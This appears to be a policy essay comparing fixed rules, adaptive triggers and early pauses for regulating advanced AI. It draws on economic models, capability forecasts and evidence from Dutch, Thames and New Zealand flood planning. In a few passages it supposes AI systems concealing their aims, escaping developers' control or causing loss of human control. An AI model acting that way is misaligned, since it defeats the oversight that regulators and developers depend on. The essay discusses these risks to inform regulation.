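The government considering licences for AI developers must decide without knowing how quickly AI will improve. Suppose there are only two possible worlds. In the fast world, very dangerous capabilities arrive within a year or two, and in the slow world they don't. The government can impose a strict rule now, impose a moderate rule now and keep it unchanged, or adopt an adaptive plan that introduces strict licensing if a trigger is met. The moderate rule is the fixed robust action because its results are tolerable in both worlds.

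The figures below are invented. Each loss combines the harm from AI, the cost of the policy and the benefits that people miss.

Monitoring for the adaptive plan costs 3 in either world. In the fast world, a timely response leaves a loss of 25 and a missed one leaves a loss of 100. In the slow world, a false alarm costs 45, as much as the strict rule would. If *d* is the chance that the response works in time and *f* is the chance of a false alarm, the plan's average losses are:

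fast world: 3 + 25*d* + 100(1 − *d*) = 103 − 75*d*

slow world: 3 + 45*f*

The table includes the adaptive plan at two values of *d*, with *f* at 0.1 in both cases.

| Policy | Loss in the fast world | Loss in the slow world | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now | 20 | 45 | 45 | 37.5 |
| Moderate fixed rule | 40 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Adaptive plan, *d* = 0.9 | 35.5 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 15.5 |
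| Adaptive plan, *d* = 0.73 | 48.3 | 7.5 | 48.3 | 28.3 |

A worst-case comparison selects the policy whose largest loss is smallest. It needs no probabilities, which makes it useful under deep uncertainty, but it does not account for how each policy performs outside its worst case.

Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the smallest loss available in the same world. In the slow world, the strict rule loses 45 and the adaptive plan would lose 7.5, so the strict rule's regret is 37.5. Comparing policies by regret means choosing the one whose largest regret is smallest. That choice can depend on which policies are compared. Without the adaptive plan, the smallest slow-world loss would be 25, and the strict rule's largest regret would fall to 20, the same as the moderate rule's.

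Expected loss weights the loss in each world by that world's probability. Planners who can't agree on a probability can still work out at what point the best choice changes. At *d* = 0.9, the adaptive plan has the lowest expected loss unless the fast world is more than about 71% likely; above that, the strict rule does better. The adaptive plan also does best on worst-case loss and regret, and its loss is lower than the moderate rule's in both worlds.

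### When the response may fail

A 90% chance of a timely response is high for a plan with several steps, because officials have to detect the change, start early enough and carry out what they promised. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, *d* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The fast-world loss then rises to about 48, so the plan's worst case is worse than that of either fixed rule, and its regret is higher than the moderate rule's.

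The plan still has a lower expected loss than the moderate rule unless the fast world is more than about 68% likely. The strict rule, however, has a lower expected loss than the plan once that probability passes about 57%. People who agree on every figure in the example could therefore choose different policies, depending on whether they want to limit the worst result or get the best average.

The adaptive plan breaks even with the moderate rule in the fast world when 103 − 75*d* = 40, or *d* = 0.84. Each of the three steps would have to succeed about 94% of the time. That is demanding for a voluntary promise, given that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before ever having to keep it.

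The failures may also not be independent. If they tend to happen together, perhaps because one underfunded agency is responsible for all three steps, *d* could be as high as 0.9. If they never happen together, *d* is 0.7. Knowing that each step is fairly reliable is therefore not enough to tell whether the plan passes.

The government can improve its chances by accepting more false alarms. In this example, *f* could rise to 0.49 before the plan did worse than the moderate rule in the slow world, which leaves a lot of room for a more sensitive trigger. If a lower trigger value raised the chances of detection and a timely start to 97% each, and raised *f* to 0.35, the plan would lose 39.5 in the fast world and 18.75 in the slow one, again beating the moderate rule in both. However, a lower trigger value would not change the chance that officials carry out the response.

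### Which risks suit a trigger

A plan can fail in more than one way, and the best response may be a fixed action for some risks and a trigger for others. Kwakkel and colleagues follow a rule that Hamarat and colleagues proposed in 2013, which assigns a fixed action to a factor that contributes to every kind of simulated failure and a trigger to a factor that contributes to only one.

Suppose the licensing government finds three ways in which criminals could use AI to shut down hospitals.

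| How the plan fails | Factor in every failure | Factor particular to this one |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers download a capable model | Hospitals run old software | Free models catch up with the best ones |
| Attackers steal a developer's model | Hospitals run old software | The developer's security is weak |
| Attackers misuse a licensed model | Hospitals run old software | Users can get around the safeguards |

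By this rule, the government should replace the old software now, because that helps whichever failure occurs. For now, it should only track the spread of free models and prepare a response, because acting immediately would be wasteful if those models stay far behind.

The rule is less convincing for the developer's security. It suggests a trigger, because weak security matters in only one of the three failures. But security takes a long time to build and a theft can't be undone, so a response begun after a warning would probably come too late. Planners need to check the lead time as well as count the failures, and use a fixed action wherever *d* would be too low.

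The result also depends on what planners simulate. Kwakkel and colleagues point out that the analysis is open-ended and that the analyst's early choices affect where it leads. If planners had not simulated model theft, the table would not include the developer's security.

### Adopting a new technology gradually

In the worked example, the government knows the losses in advance. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that gradually learns whether a technology is dangerous. The technology improves faster than the one it replaces and can spread through the whole economy, but it may cause a disaster. If it does, some industries cannot stop using it, and the damage is proportional to how capable it has become.

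Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns simply because time passes. They start with a 20% chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind, and assume that such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. If nothing has gone wrong after 20 years, the probability has fallen to about 8%. An industry should adopt the technology once:

immediate gain > rate at which disaster is likely to strike × chance of being unable to switch back × resulting loss

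The least dangerous uses pass this test first, so adoption should be gradual. It usually speeds up as people become more confident. In a numerical example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

A better technology should spread more slowly, both because the possible damage grows along with its capabilities and because losing a few years at the start matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only when a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth to the industry using it. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

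Under most if-then commitments, AI companies proceed until evidence of danger triggers restrictions. Based on their model, Acemoglu and Lensman would instead keep the most dangerous uses off limits until there is enough evidence of safety. They show that such a ban, lifted after a set time, can work better than leaving firms alone, because firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early.

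In the worked example, the government could likewise start with the strict rule, pay 3 for monitoring, and relax the rule if the world turns out to be slow. If it relaxed the rule halfway through in the slow world and kept it in the fast one, it would lose 25.5 and 23 respectively, which is a better worst case than any policy in the table. Even with a 10% chance of wrongly relaxing the rule in the fast world and losing 100, the average loss there would be only 31. But this plan depends on the legislature being willing to give up a restriction. If it never does, the loss in the slow world is 48.

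These results depend on society learning more while it waits. In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, society learns about a technology's harms only by adopting it, so delaying adoption also delays the evidence. Gans finds that in many scenarios, making firms pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. This argument is good when the harms are ordinary, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns.

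Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevents misuse. Their model is about using a technology, so it offers less guidance on whether to stop training more capable models. It also requires the technology's growth rate to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, which rules out the explosive growth some people expect from AI.

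### Limiting a developer who knows more

Governments usually know less about a new AI model than its developer does. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied a developer that learns privately as it builds a more powerful technology. Given the same evidence, this developer wants to go further than the regulator would. Development is irreversible, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or when. The regulator therefore looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer learns.

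The answer is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard limit on how far development may go, with no additional tax below the limit. The developer is then free to stop early if it gets bad news, and the regulator would agree with any such decision because the developer is the more eager of the two to continue. At the limit, the developer has to stop, however confident it is. This loses some progress when the confidence is justified, but the regulator can't distinguish justified confidence from confidence just strong enough to keep an eager developer going.

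Koh and Sanguanmoo show why the second kind is dangerous. Under many policies without a hard limit, the worst case is that each step without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, always just enough to continue, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this pattern natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, too, the absence of a disaster is real evidence of safety, but a developer that bears only part of the harm will go too far on that evidence.

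If the regulator is also learning, it should adjust the limit, but only in response to its own beliefs. A government that limited the size of training runs would raise the limit when its own evaluators found good evidence of safety, but not on a developer's assurances alone. The hard limit is therefore a fixed action while the government knows little, and becomes part of an adaptive plan as its expertise grows.

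In a second model, from *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people can learn both by developing the technology and by waiting. The best guarantee then comes from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology can advance in each period and changes with the evidence. Going slowly preserves the option of stopping later if bad news arrives.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of the policies with the best guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through. That would be valuable in AI policy, where promises have been hard to keep. But the proof covers only the regulator's own incentives in a model with one developer, not a race between countries or a minister under pressure from industry. The paper also leaves open where the limit should be and who should enforce it.

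### Acting before there is a signal

Advocates of immediate restrictions on AI development doubt that a clear signal will arrive in time. A system might conceal its aims, and a good warning might come only months before the danger. Under the proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty, countries would pause development once AI came too close to escaping control. Critics call this a race to the brink because, in their view, it lets developers approach the danger at full speed and relies on everyone being able to stop when they get there.

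Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, quantifies this concern. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan takes these figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as that group's judgements, not estimates.

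Capabilities grow slowly for most of the first year, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The monthly risk passes Gan's limit of roughly 5% for the whole industry only after about 13 months. A regulator that needed six months to respond would therefore have to start in about month seven, when little would seem to have changed.

Gan's main alternative is to pause first. The developer uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows the original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to further safety research. This policy keeps the risk within the limit even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's central assumption. The chance of catastrophe in that case is 8%. Customers get no AI services for two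 and a half years, so they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a pause of seven and a half months can be enough to keep the risk within the limit, and it loses about 4% of the five-year value. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep the risk within the limit without delaying development by more than a year. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a government that promised both low risk and a short delay would be guessing.

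In Gan's model, a later pause can be better if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves and if early findings lose their value. Both conditions are plausible. Dario Amodei, for example, thinks that safety researchers can achieve much more with current AI models than they could a few years ago. But a catastrophe could happen before a later pause starts.

The strongest evidence against acting very early comes from the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the letter seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a lot by building them. Defenders of if-then commitments make much the same argument about a pause in 2023.

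The point about learning is good, but the lack of harm so far is weaker evidence. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier model, a long period without disaster would lead an eager developer to go too far. The letter's signatories also had to decide without knowing how the next three years would go, so a good outcome doesn't by itself prove that the risk was worth taking.

How a pause affects learning also depends on what researchers do during it. In Gan's scenario, developers learn about safety roughly twice as fast as usual if they move their research computing to safety work, and half as fast as usual if they use all their computing power to serve customers. A pause on training larger models could therefore increase safety research, though researchers could not study problems that appear only in those models.

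Some advocates of slowing AI accept that a short pause in 2023 would have achieved little by itself, but they would have supported it to make later pauses more likely. They also argue that since nobody could organise a global pause within a year, governments should start slowing development before the ideal moment to stop. This is an option-value argument for acting early. But it assumes that an early pause was politically possible, and opponents reply that there has been even less support for stopping at once than for testing models and adding safeguards.

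### How much time a trigger has

The case for waiting weakened in late 2026 for anyone who trusts the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

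Their methods gave different dates for the superhuman researcher. The table compares these with a twelve-month response that started in November 2026.

| Basis of the forecast | Expected arrival | Twelve-month response |
|---|---|---|
| Their main model, adjusted to fit the latest evidence | February 2027 | 9 months late |
| Trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | 2–4 months late |
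| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | Roughly on time |
| Trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | About 7 months early |

A government that needed six months to prepare would have to reach its trigger by January 2027 to be ready for the July date, or by March for the September date. To be ready for the February date, it would have had to start before the forecast came out. Thirty days would be enough to use licensing powers already in law, but not if a legislature still had to pass them.

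The forecasts can also change quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported only slightly shorter timelines. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts in November, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They calculated from this estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

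This is also a reason to be careful with the new forecasts, since they rely heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Tying a policy to a date is also risky, because the expected date can move by a year or more within a few months. A trigger adjusts to such changes automatically, but it must still leave enough time for the response.

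The worked example shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose the chance of the fast world is between 35% and 65%, like the group's forecast for AI that outperforms top experts. If the response has a 90% chance of working in time, the adaptive plan has the lowest expected loss throughout that range. If that chance is only 73%, the strict rule does better than the adaptive plan once the fast world is more than 57% likely. If the response takes about as long as the time that remains, officials have only an even chance of starting early enough. *d* then falls to about 0.41, and one of the fixed rules does at least as well as the adaptive plan throughout the range.

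Lifland and colleagues conclude that pausing or substantially slowing the most advanced AI development is extremely urgent. Someone who thinks their dates are too early could still accept part of that conclusion. Passing the licensing law and replacing old hospital software take many months, so the government should start both now and use triggers only for steps that take days or weeks.

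## What simulations and real adaptive plans have shown

The worked example used invented losses, so it can show what an adaptive plan needs to beat a fixed rule, but not whether real plans meet that standard. Water planners have better evidence because they have tested competing plans in thousands of simulated futures and have followed two large adaptive plans, in the Netherlands and on the Thames, for more than a decade.

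### A signpost on an imaginary river

Kwakkel and colleagues compared two planning methods, DAPP and Robust Decision-Making, on the Waas, an imaginary stretch of river based on a Dutch branch of the Rhine. In Robust Decision-Making, analysts test a plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, improve it and test it again.

Each model run covered a hundred years. The runs differed in river flow, with ten possible records for each of three climates, and in land use, with seven scenarios ranging from rapid urban growth to shrinking towns. They also differed in how easily dikes broke and how much damage a flood did.

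Kwakkel and colleagues began with 5,000 simulation runs in which the government did nothing new. Total flood damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of them. Of those 972 runs, 91% combined severe climate change with urban growth, and damage exceeded €50 billion in 90% of all the runs with that combination. If the population fell, there was little reason to act even in the severe climate.

They then tested five actions, of which higher dikes and more room for the river did best. Neither was enough by itself if the climate changed and towns grew, so they tried four ways of strengthening the dike plan. Three helped, but earlier evacuation alarms did not. Finally, they added a signpost, the number of days a year with low river flow, averaged over thirty years. The government would first build dikes for a once-in-500-years flood, and would raise them to the once-in-1,000-years standard only if the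 signpost pointed strongly to severe climate change. Kwakkel and colleagues tried this plan with ordinary dikes and with much wider ones, and in both versions costs, damage and casualties all fell further. They show the improvement in charts but give no figure for the average saving.

This is weaker evidence for triggers than it looks, because the original dike plans were already adaptive. The simulated engineers kept recalculating the required dike height from observed floods, which is normal Dutch practice. The signpost also came with a second round of construction, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of stronger dikes from the benefit of waiting for a signal. A test that isolated the signal's effect would repeat the same two rounds of construction with the second on a fixed date.

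### Plans that wait for a flood

For DAPP, Kwakkel and colleagues used a search program that built pathways from up to three actions and two triggers. A trigger started the next action if a flood of a chosen size had occurred in the previous five years. The program tried 1,000 pathways in the same 200 futures, which took 200,000 runs. It kept eleven with the best compromises between cost, damage, casualties and how much each varied across futures.

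The cheaper pathways generally gave less protection. But some were nearly as effective as the most expensive ones and cost much less on average, although their costs varied more. Some variation is expected, because an adaptive plan is meant to spend money only in the futures where it is needed. A finance ministry may still dislike the uncertainty, but a planner who treats all cost variation as a flaw will underrate flexible plans.

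None of the eleven pathways gave any warning before the first flood. The signpost plan was still just one more reasonable compromise. When Kwakkel and colleagues compared it with each pathway on the same measures, neither option was better on every measure.

A likely reason is that the Waas can survive its first flood. People die and houses are ruined, but the government survives and has decades to build. A reactive trigger might therefore be tolerable for AI attacks that shut down one hospital for a day. It would be useless against an AI system that had already escaped its developer's control, because there might be no chance to respond better next time.

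### The value of a dam that can grow

Few researchers have estimated the monetary value of flexibility. In their 2024 review of 238 pathways papers, Haasnoot and colleagues found only five that used real options analysis, the usual way to calculate that value. One useful estimate comes from Mombasa, Kenya, where planners had to choose the size of a new dam without knowing whether the climate would become wetter or drier.

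Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek (2019), in *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning*, compared three designs: a small dam costing $76.5 million, a large one costing $99.2 million, and a flexible one that started small but that engineers could later raise to the large size for another $49.6 million. Unlike the Waas study, this isolates the value of flexibility, because it compares the same small dam with and without the option to enlarge it.

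Planners who built the small dam would lose $77 million compared with the best choice if the climate turned out dry, and those who built the large dam would lose $19 million if it turned out wet. The flexible dam's largest such loss, or regret, was $4 million, according to Fletcher and colleagues. The option to enlarge the dam therefore cut the largest regret by $15 million compared with the better fixed design, or about 15% of the large dam's price.

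These figures depend on discounting, which gives future spending less weight than spending today. At 3% a year, $49.6 million spent twenty years from now counts as about $27 million today. The table shows how often the flexible design was the best first choice in 1,000 simulated climates.

| What planners build | Discount rate | How often they should choose the flexible design |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | 3% | 90% |
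| Dam | None | About 20% |
| Desalination plant, added to a large dam | None | Over 80% |

Without discounting, planners should usually build the large dam at once, because it holds 50% more water for only 30% more money. Desalination plants have smaller economies of scale, so starting small makes sense even without discounting.

AI policy has both kinds of investment. A government can add evaluators a few at a time, as it can desalination capacity. A law is more like a dam, because passing a weak law may take a legislature almost as much effort as passing a strong one, and the next opportunity may be years away. That is a reason to include the full licensing power in the first law, even if the power stays dormant.

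The flexible dam stayed at its original size in about 90% of the simulations in which planners chose it. A dormant licensing power might never be used either, but that would not show that enacting it was a mistake.

Fletcher and colleagues also calculated in advance how much planners would learn, whereas most adaptive plans just assume that useful information will arrive. The team simulated observations every twenty years and gave more weight to the climate models that best fitted those observations. The planners in this model always enlarged the dam when the calculation favored it, but a real city might have spent the money on something else.

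### The Dutch record

Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017), in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*, describe how governments have used the method. Several of the team worked on the Dutch or Thames plans, so they know the difficulties first-hand but also have reason to judge the plans favorably.

They report that pathways helped both countries agree on a long-term plan and keep options open. In a Dutch survey, people who had worked on the strategies gave the method 4.6 out of 5 for bringing long-term goals into short-term decisions. They had the most trouble finding tipping points, valuing flexibility, coordinating with other organisations' investments and working out how measures affected one another.

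Planners for the freshwater supply tried to calculate when they would need the next set of measures, but had to put the work on hold because the government's objectives were too imprecise. The objectives for river floods were clear, but river flow naturally varies so much that even rapid climate change could take three or four decades to show up reliably in measurements. Neither problem arose on the coast, which the Dutch protect by adding sand offshore. They can add more each year if the sea rises faster, so they don't need a tipping point. Governments could adjust some AI measures in the same way, such as the number of models they test each year.

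Much of the Dutch spending would have made sense without any signposts. Bloemen and colleagues attribute roughly 60% of the need for better flood defences to overdue maintenance and outdated safety standards. The new standards, which took effect in 2017, are a fixed robust action within a plan known for being adaptive, because they assume considerable climate change by 2050 and a population of 20 million, close to the high end of the official scenarios.

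The Delta Programme has a Signal Group that advises on whether new developments justify changing the strategy. The programme's *Signal Group* page lists Marjolijn Haasnoot, who helped develop DAPP, as a member. The group recommended exploring the limits of the country's present water use, according to slides published by Eurisy (2022). In its 2022 advice, it called for a decision on whether to build homes in flood-prone areas but did not favor either option (Delta Programme Signal Group, 2023). It later raised the possibility of abrupt climate change (Delta Programme Signal Group, 2024), which matters because pathways work best when conditions change gradually.

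This is useful advice, but in these examples monitoring led to studies and questions rather than a prepared response, as it did when the group saw signs of faster sea-level rise. The group's position has also been modest. An external evaluation published by the Delta Programme (2022) recommended making the group more visible and reconsidering its remit. Two years later the programme chose a light form of organisation and confirmed the group's original advisory task (Delta Programme, 2024).

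The scheduled reviews may have more effect. When delta commissioner Co Verdaas presented the latest one in September 2026, he recommended raising spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing from about 1% of GDP (about €11 billion a year) to at least 2%, DutchNews.nl reported. The government still had to find the money.

Even for sea level rise, the value of early warning remains unclear. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea level rise*, written by Dutch scientists and policymakers, recommends further research on whether warning systems can support timely decisions.

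### The Thames and England's simpler rule

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan protects London from tidal floods and has options for a rise in extreme water levels of up to 2.7 metres by 2100. If levels rise by 90 centimetres, London might need a new barrier by 2070. Bloemen and colleagues describe ten indicators that planners check every five years, with a full review of the plan every ten years. The first five-year check raised the familiar problem of telling a trend from natural variation.

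The ten-year review of the Thames Estuary plan is the clearest case of a real plan adapting. In 2023 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Pathways plans are designed to allow this kind of change to the timing of a planned action. But the change came from a scheduled review rather than an automatic trigger, and it left 27 years to do the work.

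Adaptive planning has since become a core ambition of England's flood strategy, according to the Environment Agency's *Evidence to support an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management*. England also provides one of the few direct comparisons with a fixed rule, in research by Kuklicke and Demeritt cited by Bloemen and colleagues. Official guidance required river planners to allow for peak flows 20% higher than today's, while the guidance for the coast changed as the science of sea-level rise improved.

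Experts regarded the 20% rule as a makeshift estimate at best, but it changed local plans. The more sophisticated coastal guidance worked less well because it made organisations more anxious about whether and how to adapt. One comparison of two different hazards isn't conclusive, but it suggests that officials may find a crude fixed rule easier to act on than a better rule that keeps changing. An AI regulator could face the same choice between one security standard for every large model and a standard that depends on each new round of tests.

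### Retreat on the Hutt River

New Zealand's national guidance for coastal planning uses DAPP, and councils there have worked on signals and triggers for rising seas. Haasnoot and colleagues call this an important example of the method moving into practice, but in general found little evidence that anyone had carried out pathways plans. The coastal plans are therefore good evidence that councils can agree on triggers, but we can learn almost nothing from them about what happens when the sea reaches one.

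The best-documented decision in New Zealand is about flood protection on the Hutt River, near Wellington. Planners had worked out how to spread the protection over time, but residents asked the council to move people out and make room for the river early, because the money was available and might not be later. They also thought it unfair to leave the affected households in doubt for years. Comparing the pathways helped people see that they preferred a large early action to waiting, and monitoring did not change the decision.

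Haasnoot and colleagues give three reasons why governments have fully implemented so few pathways worldwide. Planning law is mostly designed for fixed plans, officials don't want to leave builders uncertain about the rules, and developers press for quick profits while politicians serve short terms. American courts have also rejected adaptive water plans for not specifying how agencies would meet their legal duties. Van Buuren, Lawrence and colleagues studied England, New Zealand and the Netherlands, and argue that success depends heavily on each country's administrative tradition.

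Even if every adaptive plan succeeded, doubt about the method would remain because, as Dewar and colleagues warned, there is no competing plan to compare it with. If London doesn't flood before 2050, the adaptive plan may be the reason, but building higher walls in 2012 might also have prevented flooding. Researchers can compare the two approaches in simulations, but only with simulated officials.

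### How far the evidence carries over to AI

AI capabilities change much faster than rivers, so the trend exceeds measurement error within months instead of decades. Evaluators can also repeat a test the next day, while flood planners must wait for the next flood. Responding in time is the harder part. The Environment Agency can wait ten years between full reviews, but a government would need one every 3.6 months if it wanted the time horizon to no more than double between reviews.

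Sea level is also a better indicator than any AI test because its meaning stays the same, while a benchmark can become useless within a year or two. Capability tests are quick to repeat, but catastrophes caused by AI would be even rarer than great floods, so evaluators have little data on which test results come before real harm.

Dutch water planners have a commissioner, a law and a dedicated fund. When the government adopted the strategy, €17 billion had been allocated up to 2028. Even so, 43% of respondents to a 2013 survey worried about keeping the programme adaptive once responsibility returned to ministries and local governments. AI policy has no comparable institutions or funding. One government may control the law while another controls the chip factories and a company has the only good measurements. In the Waas model, cooperation with upstream countries is one uncertain factor among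 several, but for AI, cooperation between countries might determine whether the whole plan works.

Concealment is a bigger obstacle. AI developers can influence the measurements as well as the decision, whereas property developers may want a government to ignore rising water but can't lower the reading on a tide gauge. The water studies include plenty of noise but nobody trying to distort the measurements, so their results are probably too favourable to AI triggers that rely on developers' own evidence.

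The lesson from water management about sunk costs does apply to AI governance. Bloemen and colleagues warn that each improvement to an existing system can make it harder to switch to a different one later. Dutch planners who keep raising dikes have more to lose if they eventually need to let the water in. Likewise, a government that spends years building up voluntary testing may be reluctant to replace it with licences that would end developers' cooperation. Reviewers should therefore ask what would be lost by leaving the present policy, as well as whether it still works.

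The evidence from water management applies best to the parts of AI policy that most resemble flood defence. A health ministry that hardens hospitals against cyberattacks controls much of the work, can inspect the results and doesn't need an AI developer's permission. The evidence gives much less support to rules for the developers themselves.

### Simulating AI policy

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using simulation models to look for robust AI policies. A related idea is a consultancy that would adapt a shared model to the needs of individual think tanks. The software Kwakkel and colleagues used is freely available, but no finished model of this kind seems to exist for AI policy. Gan's model of pauses tests different assumptions about safety research but follows a single development scenario.

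A very small, made-up example illustrates what such a model could do. Suppose a government starts its response when time horizons reach 16 hours and has to finish before they reach 160 hours. It knows only that time horizons double every 2 to 8 months and that its response will take 6 to 18 months. If it tries 5,000 combinations spread evenly over these ranges, the response comes too late in about 27% of them.

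In about 60% of these failures, the doubling time is under four months and the response takes more than a year. When both conditions hold, the response is late 98% of the time. The government can't choose the doubling time, but it could draft its law in advance. If that kept every response to a year or less, failures would fall from 27% to 12% of the combinations. These percentages show which preparation would help most, but they are not probabilities, because nobody knows whether every doubling time in the range is equally likely.

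A serious model would need many more factors, including how developers react to the rules, how far free AI models lag behind the best ones and how often officials fail to act. It would also have to test wide ranges of values. Kwakkel and colleagues varied dike strength by 10% in either direction, while AI experts can disagree about the pace of progress by a factor of two or more. If several think tanks used the same model, they would all miss whatever it left out.

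Researchers could still use such a model to make the comparison missing from the Waas study. They could simulate the same AI restriction in the same futures three times, starting it immediately, on a fixed date, and when a trigger is reached. They could then make the simulated developers hide some of their results and see how much of the trigger's advantage remained.
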